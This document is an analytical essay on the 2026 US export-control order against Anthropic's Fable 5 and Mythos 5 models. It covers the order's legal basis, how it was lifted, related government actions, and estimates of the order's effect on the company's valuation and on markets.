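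Accounts of the next few hours conflict. David Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that Amodei refused. Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of discussion, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence and disputed that the flaw was serious.

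The letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain an "individually-validated license" before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the copy described in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed on sale.

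The order left Americans free to use both models, but they lost access too, because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A developer that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept the American ones. Collecting that information would be expensive and would annoy many users, but it could limit the business lost to another such order.

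### The legal basis that Commerce did not publish

The government did not publish the letter, but Bloomberg did on 16 June. In it, Lutnick relied on a regulation about exports that could serve military intelligence in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. He also cited a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

The regulation was a poor fit for the order. As the Harvard essay points out, it concerns a defined set of countries, while the order covered foreigners of every nationality, and Lutnick did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to restrict the mere use of a model under export-control law.

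On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice steps that the Act sets out for identifying an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. Kessler testified in July that nobody had carried out an interagency review and that an is-informed letter did not need one. His testimony does not settle whether the emerging-technology section required public notice.

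Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not a release of technology. Commerce lifted the order a week later, leaving a court little time to decide the question.

Some observers thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing the first Mythos model as too dangerous to release broadly. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), remarked that if a company describes its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word". The immediate trigger was a jailbreak, so Girnus's explanation is incomplete at best. But he is right that officials can use a developer's public warnings about its product to justify controlling it. A developer that expects this has a financial reason to play down what its models can do.

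### How Commerce lifted the order

Commerce released the models in stages. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick lifted the controls on Mythos 5 for an approved list of organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed under control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, in which he also reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, probably because it had a small number of known users whom the government could approve by name.

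A second letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models after 18 days. Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 on 1 July. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), Lutnick based the decision on Anthropic's agreement to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious activity involving the models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke the agreement or if circumstances changed.

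Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a fuller list of commitments. The company promised government evaluators earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, staff to work with the evaluators, and a "significant compute allocation" for testing and research. It also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The settlement therefore took some of the company's computing power and staff time and made its product slightly worse.

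No statute required these commitments, and Anthropic's rivals had not necessarily made them. In the same post, Anthropic called for "strong regulation" that would apply equally to all frontier developers. This request is consistent with Amodei's earlier support for government power to block unsafe models, but such regulation would also relieve Anthropic of a competitive disadvantage. The request alone does not show which reason mattered more.

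### OpenAI's restricted launch

Soon after the June order, an administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats. Within two weeks, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

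OpenAI released the model on 26 June to about 20 companies. The limit covered all three versions, including Luna, which OpenAI had designed to be fast and cheap. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had approved the participants. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "shared" their participation with the government. The difference matters because a government that can reject a company's customers has much more power than one that is only told their names.

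OpenAI said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", but it complied with the request as the strongest path to a wider release. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The administration then dropped the restrictions. OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*), 13 days after the preview began.

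OpenAI lost about two weeks on a new product, while Anthropic had to withdraw products that customers were already using. OpenAI had also agreed to a request, whereas Anthropic had received an order, but that legal distinction may have meant little in practice because the request came so soon after the order. When a congressman asked in July whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. One person familiar with the June order had already told Axios that its ultimate effect would be to make companies unwilling to cross the White House (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

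### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a "supply chain risk" in early March. Anthropic had wanted to bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to use them "for any lawful purpose". Kahn explains that the designation required the military to stop using Anthropic's models and barred defence contractors from using them on government contracts. In February, President Trump had also ordered all federal agencies to stop using the models.

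The designation restricts who may use Anthropic's models on the government's behalf, but a bank in London or a hospital in Ohio can still buy them. An export control takes away foreign customers and in principle leaves the American government free to buy. A company with few defence customers could therefore lose little from the designation but a large part of its business to an export control.

Some officials linked the two measures. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel Anthropic, but Sacks denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute. Hegseth's reaction makes the suspicion of retaliation harder to dismiss, though it is not evidence that he caused the order.

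Rozenshtein considered the designation legally dubious but the export order at least plausible. A federal appeals court has since upheld the designation, and that ruling still stood in mid-November, according to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The firm also notes that a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

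### Export controls as a means of discipline

In October 2026 the news outlet The Information asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, whether export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, and he said they were (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He cited past limits on exporting encryption as a precedent. He also said the government had put Anthropic under export controls within two hours of the company's refusal to pull back the jailbroken model.

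Michael is a vice chair of the SI Force and handles the government's relationship with frontier developers, so his view carries some weight. He does not run the Commerce Department, which issues the letters, and he spoke of acting only if there were "a real issue". But if officials do use export controls to secure cooperation, a developer's risk depends partly on its relationship with them. Two companies with equally capable models could face very different risks, and neither could work out its risk from a published threshold.

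### China's draft list

China has proposed to control AI exports through a public list. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of their catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The draft adds 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). It would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on important state data, and of AI agents that serve national defence, critical information infrastructure or core government work.

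Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry presented the revision as routine and not directed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places it among Beijing's efforts to limit transfers of technology it considers vital to its competition with Washington, a motive that could coexist with a routine update.

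The draft covers deploying a model that contains restricted technology abroad, but excludes access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on someone else's servers. Running a model on foreign servers normally requires sending its weights there, so the draft would in effect control the weights of some models. It could also affect Chinese developers that publish their weights, if officials decided that a model contained restricted technology and that publishing it counted as an export. Under the draft, a Chinese developer could continue to serve foreign customers by API from servers in China, whereas Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to Fable 5 even though the model's weights had never left the company's control.

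## Estimating what controlled status would take off a valuation

Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when they put another $65 billion into the company (Fiegerman, 2026, *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*). The Commerce Department's order arrived the next month. An export control could reduce that valuation by almost nothing or by more than 40%, depending on how long the control lasted and whom it covered. These estimates are rough and rest partly on guesses, but working through them shows which guesses matter.

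### How a control costs a developer money

Losing foreign customers is the most direct cost. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese news report on its IPO documents, Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). That share may have changed, because the company has grown fast. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) puts its revenue for all of 2025 at $4.6 billion, less than it earned in the first three months of 2026.

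A developer that cannot tell foreign users from Americans loses domestic sales too, as Anthropic did in June. Eastmoney reports that partners such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales. Anthropic would probably have to rely on those partners to check who was using its models, which may make sorting users especially awkward.

Foreign staff barred from a model by the deemed-export rule can no longer improve it or use it as a tool. Anthropic told investors that its models write much of its code and "increasingly perform our research" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Losing this access would delay products. A 30-day delay took about 0.8% off the value of the hypothetical developer with distant profits.

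Customers who still have access may worry about losing it. Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, said businesses "can't rely on something that could be switched off". Companies were already wary of long contracts in case a competitor released a better model, and the order gave them another reason to spread their spending. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a think tank, told Axios this was a big advantage for open models, which no government can switch off remotely.

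Anthropic's customers can leave easily. Usage-based sales, where customers pay for how much they use the models, made up 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that much of the company's revenue comes without any long-term commitment. A bank with no such commitment could move half its work to a second supplier without breaking a contract.

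Investors may want a higher return to bear the risk of another order. Four days after the June order, Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors now had to ask whether Anthropic's valuation allowed for a government that would switch off its flagship product overnight. Raising the required return by one percentage point reduced the hypothetical developer's value by 17%.

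Some effects of controlled status could raise a valuation. Developers often sell their most powerful models below cost at first, and Axios points out that the June order shortened the period in which Anthropic was subsidising Fable 5. A control that covered every developer might hurt a company's rivals more than the company itself. A government that thought a model important enough to control might buy more of it.

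Anthropic could not have counted on that last gain. Government agencies account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). Roytburg reports that in June the Pentagon announced it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models.

### The formula

To estimate the expected loss, list the ways a government might control the developer's models, and give each scenario a probability and a share of the company's value that it would destroy. Then multiply each pair and add the results:

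expected loss = sum over scenarios of (probability × share of value lost)

The scenarios must not overlap, and their probabilities, including the probability of no control at all, must add up to 100%.

The share of value lost depends on whether the control is temporary or lasting. For a temporary shutdown, the direct loss is

share of revenue from the models × days / 365 ÷ ratio of company value to annual revenue

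For a lasting control, let *R* be the share of future revenue that the developer loses and *h* the share of value it loses because investors want a higher return. The total share lost is then

1 − (1 − *R*) × (1 − *h*)

This assumes that profits fall in proportion to revenue, which is convenient but too kind to a developer with large fixed costs.

### An 18-day shutdown

Start with a shutdown like the one in June, which lasted 18 days. Assume that the two models would have brought in 20% of revenue during that time, and that Anthropic was worth 20 times its annual revenue. The 20% is a guess. The ratio is close to the real one, because Anthropic had disclosed a revenue run rate (recent sales scaled up to a full year) of $47 billion in May, according to Quartz (2026), and $965 billion is about 20.5 times that. The loss is then

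20% × 18 / 365 ≈ 1% of a year's revenue

1% ÷ 20 ≈ 0.05% of the company's value, or about $0.5 billion

The true figure was probably lower. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, and paying subscribers could use it at no extra charge for the first two weeks. Customers could also switch to Anthropic's older models, which stayed on sale. The calculation also leaves out any costs that Anthropic avoided, including the cloud companies' share of sales through their platforms. According to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, Anthropic counts the full amount of such a sale as revenue and records the cloud company's share as an expense.

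If the shutdown led customers who provide 2% of revenue to leave permanently, Anthropic would lose about 2% of its value, or $19 billion, which is 40 times the direct loss from 18 days of missed sales.

Anthropic's later results rule out a mass departure of customers but not a loss of 2%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17.0 billion in the third, while quarterly growth slowed from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown mainly to the quality of Anthropic's models compared with its rivals', along with data-retention issues with Fable and possibly a seasonal dip. With revenue changing this much, the figures would not reveal the loss of a few customers because of the shutdown, and they would not reflect a customer that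 had only begun to test a second supplier.

Short shutdowns could also become expensive if officials kept ordering them. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst whom Roytburg interviewed, expected Anthropic and the administration to make up within days, "and then in six weeks it'll happen again". If another 18-day shutdown followed every six weeks of normal service, the models would be unavailable 30% of the time. If they would otherwise bring in 20% of revenue, Anthropic would lose 6% of its revenue every year, and so about $58 billion of its value.

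### Lasting licences and a domestic-only limit

Under one lasting control, every foreign user needs a licence. Some applications fail, and some customers go elsewhere instead of waiting. Under another, the government permanently limits the developer to domestic users.

| Input | Licences for foreign users | Domestic users only |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign share of revenue (Anthropic's 2025 figure) | 33% | 33% |
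| Share of foreign revenue lost (assumed) | 30% | 100% |
| Share of domestic revenue lost (assumed) | 2% | 5% |
| Extra annual return that investors want (assumed) | 0.25 points | 0.5 points |
| **Revenue lost for good** | 11.3% | 36.7% |
| **Value lost** | 15.6%, or $151 billion | 42.6%, or $411 billion |

The domestic losses allow for Americans who dislike identity checks and for American companies that leave because their foreign employees cannot use the models. The table converts the extra return investors want into lost value using the hypothetical developer from earlier, whose value falls by 4.9% if they want an extra quarter of a percentage point and by 9.4% if they want an extra half point.

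The domestic-only column treats every model the company sells as controlled. If foreigners could still buy older models, as they could in June, the company would lose less at first. But customers who can get a newer model from a competitor may not pay much for an old one, so the difference would probably shrink over time.

Neither column includes the cost of excluding foreign researchers. If losing them permanently put the company a year behind schedule, the remaining value would fall by about 9%.

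### Adding the probabilities

Nobody knows how likely these scenarios are. The probabilities in the next table are purely illustrative and cover a period of three years.

| Scenario | Probability (assumed) | Value lost if it happens | Contribution to expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-day shutdown | 30% | 0.05% | $0.1 billion |
| Licences for foreign users | 10% | 15.6% | $15.1 billion |
| Domestic users only | 2% | 42.6% | $8.2 billion |
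| No control | 58% | 0% | $0 |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **About $23 billion, or 2.4%** |

The shutdown is by far the most likely control in the table, but it accounts for less than 1% of the expected loss. Investors worried about a repeat of June should therefore care mostly about whether the next order would be harder to lift.

The market price could fall by less than 2.4% when a government threatens a control, because investors may already have allowed for some of the risk. The Pentagon's designation had given them some warning by May 2026, but a global export order against a commercial model had no precedent, so the $965 billion valuation probably included little or no discount for one.

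### Which inputs matter most

Changing one input at a time shows where better information would help. Each row starts again from the expected loss of about $23 billion.

| Change | Addition to expected loss |
|---|---|
| The temporary shutdown lasts 36 days instead of 18 | $0.1 billion |
| Investors want twice as much extra return under both lasting controls | $4.8 billion |
| Customers who provide 2% of revenue leave for good after the temporary shutdown | $5.8 billion |
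| The foreign share of revenue is a half instead of a third | $7.1 billion |
| The chance of a domestic-only limit is 4% instead of 2% | $8.2 billion |
| Licences cost the company 60% of its foreign revenue instead of 30% | $9.2 billion |
| The chance of a licence regime is 20% instead of 10% | $15.1 billion |
| Half of the company's costs are fixed, and its normal profit margin is 30% | $19.6 billion |

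The last row makes the largest difference. A company with a 30% margin spends $70 to earn $100. If it loses $10 of sales and can cut all its costs in proportion, it saves $7, so its profit falls 10%, from $30 to $27. If half of its costs are fixed, it saves only $3.50, and its profit falls 22%. With fixed costs that high, a domestic-only limit would destroy about 81% of the company's value instead of 43%.

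Anthropic's fixed costs are very large. By early November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all of them for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so the company needs its sales to keep growing. One equipment lease will cost $125.2 billion over five years. Franzen adds that some of the contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity it does not use, and that failing to meet certain obligations could put the company in default on other agreements.

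Anthropic could still adjust to some extent. It has at times wanted more computing power than cloud providers would sell it, so it might use the capacity freed by losing foreign customers to serve more Americans. It also spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term computing, which costs significantly more than capacity under its multi-year contracts, and it could let those arrangements lapse first. It held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to Rijo. An 18-day shutdown would not come close to threatening its ability to pay its bills, but a control that lasted for years while those bills kept growing could.

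### What Anthropic told investors

Before a company first sells shares to the public in the United States, it must file an S-1, which describes its business and the risks to it. Anthropic publicly filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Nolan counts about 94 pages on risks out of roughly 300.

According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic warns in the filing that export restrictions like those of June could return, last longer or spread to other models. It also says that people of certain nationalities may need authorisation to use its technology or source code, even inside the United States. These warnings are much the same as the scenarios above, but the company does not say how likely it thinks any of them are.

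Zhou also reports that Anthropic admits that its measures for complying with export controls have not always worked, that it has voluntarily disclosed violations, and that outsiders have got around its controls. Under a licence regime, the company would have many more users to check and more chances to make a mistake. The estimate leaves out fines and legal costs, so it is somewhat too low on that account.

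Anthropic's warnings about political backlash go beyond export controls. It says it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" as a result of the president's February order to federal agencies and the Pentagon's designation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). "Material" here means roughly large enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

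Losing every government contract would cost Anthropic less than 1% of its revenue, and so less than about $10 billion of its value. Most of the danger must therefore come from commercial customers. Nolan reports a warning in the filing that customers might delay or abandon purchases because of the Pentagon dispute, or demand extra protection in their contracts. If private customers providing 2% of revenue left to avoid being associated with a company the government disliked, Anthropic would lose more than twice as much as it would by losing all its government business.

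Other warnings concern rules that do not yet exist. In Zhou's summary, Washington might bar Anthropic from serving customers with links to China, and stricter regulation in the West might let competitors elsewhere grow faster. Nolan also lists nationalisation among the political risks in the filing. Nationalisation would need its own row in the scenario table, and the loss would depend almost entirely on how much the government paid shareholders. If it paid half the shares' value, even a 1% chance of nationalisation would add about $5 billion to the expected loss.

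The length of this list is weak evidence of how much risk an investor faces. As Deccan Chronicle notes, companies routinely warn that policy changes could hurt them, and SpaceX did so in its filing. Shareholders can sue a company that leaves out an important risk, so its lawyers have reason to include remote ones. The figures for revenue and commitments are better evidence than the warnings, because a company can be held to them and readers can use them directly in the calculation.

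### Applying the estimate to OpenAI

OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it raised money in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). If a third of its revenue were foreign, as at Anthropic, a domestic-only limit would take about $363 billion off its value under the same assumptions. If half were foreign, the loss would be about $485 billion. The foreign share is one of the first figures to look for in OpenAI's accounts.

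The probabilities need separate thought. OpenAI agreed to limit its June launch when the administration asked, and it had no public feud with the Pentagon, so officials may be less likely to send it a restrictive letter. But Chorzempa told Axios that customers would expect the government to see serious security risks in future OpenAI and Google models as well. OpenAI could then lose some cautious foreign customers over an order that named only Anthropic, while gaining others who had to replace Fable 5.

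## What markets did when controls were imposed

The probabilities in the scenario estimate were guesses, but market prices offer a rough check on them, because traders who think a control has become more likely should pay less for shares in the developer it would hurt. The June order against Anthropic is a poor test, since the company had no listed shares and a peace deal sent stocks sharply higher before the next trading day. Older export controls provide better evidence of what a control can cost, though none of them restricted an AI model.

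### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher uses older prices to work out how the share normally moves with the market, and then subtracts that normal movement from what happened around the event:

abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Here *β* is the percentage by which the share typically moves when the market moves 1%, and *α* is its average daily drift. If the market rises 3% on the day of an announcement, a share with a *β* of 1.2 and no drift has a predicted return of 3.6%. If the share rises only 2%, its abnormal return is −1.6%, even though its price went up.

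A cumulative abnormal return is the sum of a share's abnormal returns over several days. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) estimated each share's normal behaviour from prices 150 to 50 trading days before an export control, then followed it from 10 days before the announcement to 20 days after. Starting before the announcement lets a researcher see whether the news had leaked.

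The method needs a price set by heavy trading, a date on which investors learned the news, and no other important news at the same time. A researcher averaging over hundreds of events can tolerate some unrelated news, because good and bad surprises tend to cancel out, but a researcher studying a single event can't rely on this.

Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, looked at how bond yields moved around 47 AI model releases between late 2022 and 2025. The releases were close enough together that many of the periods around them overlapped, so he used a regression to divide each day's movement among the releases.

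It is also hard to find dates on which the news surprised traders. The administration lifted the order against Anthropic on the evening of 30 June, but Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) notes that its sources had predicted the return of Fable 5 the week before. Traders had probably priced in much of the good news before the official announcement.

### The market reaction in June 2026

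The start of the order is much easier to date. The letter reached Anthropic on a Friday after the US stock market had closed, so investors could not trade American shares on the news until Monday 15 June. By then the United States and Iran had reached a preliminary deal to end the war in the Middle East.

The Nasdaq rose 3.07% that Monday (CBA Newsroom, *Wall Street rallies on US-Iran deal and oil price slide*, 2026). AI stocks also rallied, and an index of chipmakers jumped about 5.5% to a record close (Randewich, *Live Markets*). The rally followed the US-Iran peace deal, which would have masked any damage the order did to these companies.

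Amazon has invested in Anthropic and hosts its models, but even a real effect on its shares would have been too small to notice. If Amazon owned a tenth of Anthropic, and Anthropic's value fell 3.7% from $965 billion, Amazon would lose about $3.6 billion, or less than 0.2% of a company worth $2 trillion. Amazon's shares rose 3.12%, according to Trading Economics' *US Stocks Extend Rise on US-Iran Deal* (2026). Its abnormal return was practically zero if its *β* was 1, but about −0.6% if its *β* was 1.2.

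The largest move was in Hong Kong, where shares in the Chinese developer Zhipu closed up 32.8% on the same Monday. Chang reported in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm launches open-source GLM-5.2 model* that Zhipu had just released its most powerful model. JPMorgan and Bank of America had also raised their bets on the company, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026). Investors therefore had at least two reasons to buy besides the controls.

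These reasons may not be separate. The Miami Herald's *Anthropic ban forces investor rethink of political risk* reports that Zhipu unveiled the model within hours of Anthropic's withdrawal. If Zhipu hurried the launch to win Anthropic's customers, the order partly caused the launch, and no statistical adjustment could cleanly separate their effects.

Zhipu's shares also swing sharply without US government action. A week later they rose as much as 42% in one morning (Chang and Feng, *Zhipu AI market cap tops HK$1 trillion*). In July they fell 35.1% in two days when Moonshot, another Chinese developer, released its Kimi K3 model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, suggests that investors saw Kimi K3 as one more credible supplier competing with companies like Zhipu. That would fit the June rise, which came just after customers abroad had lost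 a supplier. But Taboga does not claim to have isolated the effect of the release, because company earnings, a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting with Iran all came at the same time.

The most direct evidence is the price of a contract on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange, that lets traders bet on the value of Anthropic's private shares. The price fell about 3.7% after the order, according to Yellow's *Anthropic Pre-IPO Bets Slide After US Ban Hits Claude Fable 5*. Crypto exchanges stay open at weekends, so traders could react before Monday.

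Few people traded in this market, so one large seller could move the price. The contract's holders owned no Anthropic shares, and many large investors would never use such an exchange. A 3.7% fall was also not unusual for this kind of contract. In Taboga's figures for July, a similar contract on OpenAI fell 5.0% in two days without any order against OpenAI.

### What the 3.7% fall implies

Suppose for the moment that the contract was accurate and that the whole fall reflected fear of lasting controls. If such controls would destroy 40% of Anthropic's value, then

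rise in perceived probability = 3.7% ÷ 40% ≈ 9 percentage points

Traders who had seen no risk of lasting controls would now put the chance at about 9%. If they had already put it at 10%, the same fall would imply a new estimate of about 19%.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed loss:

| Lasting control | Value lost if it happens | Rise in probability implied by a 3.7% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for foreign users | 15.6% | 24 points |
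| Round figure used above | 40% | 9 points |
| Domestic users only, with high fixed costs | 81% | 5 points |

The calculation also attributes the entire fall to one cause. If traders expected Anthropic to lose 2% of its value because customers had lost confidence in it, only 1.7% would remain to explain, and the implied rise in probability, assuming a 40% loss, would be about four percentage points.

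Traders may instead have wanted a higher return for holding a riskier asset. Raising the required return from 10% to about 10.2% would lower the value of the hypothetical developer with distant profits by 3.7%, even if expected sales stayed the same.

The scenario estimate gave lasting controls a 12% chance over three years, which is not far from the nine percentage points here, but neither figure confirms the other, because the 12% was invented and the nine points depend on an assumed loss and a doubtful price. The calculation is more useful for testing other people's claims. For example, anyone who thinks the order made a ruinous control 50 percentage points more likely has to explain why the contract did not fall by about 20%.

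### The November flotation

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company sold them at $83 each and raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The first trade was at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*, 2026).

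The price then fell to about $97 within half an hour and closed at $97.17, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). At that price Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) gives just over $1.3 trillion, perhaps because it leaves out some classes of shares or employees' rights to future shares.

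Anthropic was therefore worth far more after the June order than before it. Comparing its valuation with its annual revenue shows that much of the increase came from sales growth. The May revenue figure is the run rate Anthropic disclosed, and the later figure is its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| | May 2026 | November, at the offer price | November, first-day close |
|---|---|---|---|
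| Value | $965 billion | About $1.49 trillion | About $1.75 trillion |
| Annual revenue | $47 billion | $68 billion | $68 billion |
| Value ÷ revenue | 20.5 | 21.9 | 25.7 |

On these figures, investors paid slightly more for each dollar of Anthropic's sales in November than in May, even at the offer price. But sales had probably grown since the third quarter. If they were 7% higher by the flotation, the ratio of valuation to sales at the offer price would be the same as in May. If they had grown more than that, it would be lower.

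Growth clearly outweighed any discount that investors applied for political risk. They may still have applied one, but nobody knows what the shares would have sold for if the Commerce Department had never sent its letter. The expected loss of 2.4% in the scenario estimate is about $2.30 a share at the first-day close. The price fell by more than six times that in its first half hour of trading.

Investors can't have overlooked the risk entirely. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company's filing described the June restrictions and warned of "disproportionate regulatory action" over its views on AI safety. Investors may reasonably have worried less than in June, because the government had since lifted the order. But Emil Michael of the Pentagon had endorsed export controls as a means of discipline only the month before.

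The 17% gain on the first day adds little evidence about how investors viewed regulation. Banks often price a new share below what they expect it to fetch, so that the whole offering sells. US indexes also hit seven-month lows that day (Stan 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). Jensen Huang had just resigned as head of Nvidia in a scandal that Tangermann expected to bring more scrutiny of export controls. An investor could easily have been nervous about regulation and still have bought the shares at $83.

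Now that Anthropic's shares are listed and actively traded, the next order will be easier to study. But a researcher who wanted 150 trading days of earlier prices, as in the New York Fed study, would have to wait until the summer of 2027.

### Whether investors price AI policy at all

In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (September 2026), Shen studied the wider stock market using 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025. Shen sorted the articles' topics into types of risk, then measured how strongly each company's shares moved with unexpected changes in the coverage of each type. If investors dislike being exposed to a risk, shares that expose them to it should earn higher returns on average.

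Four types of risk had enough coverage to measure: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm. Only misinformation had a reliable effect. Investors who bought the shares that rose most with coverage of misinformation, and bet against those that rose least, would have earned an extra 0.49% to 0.57% a month, or roughly 6% to 7% a year, after adjustment for standard influences on returns.

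The "misinformation" label is misleading, because the peaks in that coverage came mainly from news about AI policy, including the passage of the EU's AI Act and American executive orders. Shen thinks such news tends to make policy clearer. Shares that do well when policy becomes clearer do badly when it is uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them.

If Shen is right, this supports the assumption that uncertain AI policy lowers valuations. But Shen interpreted the misinformation measure after seeing the results, and another reader of the same articles might explain the peaks differently. The data also end six months before the order against Anthropic.

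The result may not apply to an order against Anthropic alone, because investors mainly demand extra return for risks that affect many of their shares at once. Such an order might barely change the return they want, while a licensing regime for every frontier developer could change it considerably.

### American suppliers that lost Chinese customers

The New York Fed study is much stronger evidence than anything from June, because it covers 250 events and 156 American companies between 2010 and 2022. In each event, the Commerce Department added a Chinese company to one of its restricted lists, and Crosignani and colleagues measured how the shares of the Chinese company's American suppliers moved. Most of the suppliers made electronics or industrial machinery, so the results concern more than chips.

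The suppliers' shares fell 2.5% more than expected in the 20 days after the announcement. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and all of them together lost about $130 billion. The shares had shown no significant abnormal movement in the 10 days before, which suggests that the news had not leaked much and that the suppliers were not already in trouble.

Compared with similar exporters, affected suppliers' revenue also fell 8.6%, and their operating profit fell by 25% of its average. Profit thus fell about three times as much as revenue in percentage terms, as one would expect of companies with large fixed costs. The scenario estimate was most sensitive to the assumption about how much profit falls when revenue does, and the study suggests that assuming a proportional fall is too optimistic.

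The accounting figures may be a little high because the researchers left out 17 cases in which a supplier's share price had reacted more to a later listing of the same Chinese customer than to the first. They did this to concentrate on listings that mattered, and they report that including these cases gives similar but less precise results.

Suppliers lost more business than the law required. They became 50% to 75% more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, perhaps because they feared those customers would resell the goods. Over the next three years, they did not offset the losses with new customers at home or in allied countries. An AI developer under a licence regime might similarly turn away foreign customers it could legally serve, because a mistake could bring criminal penalties.

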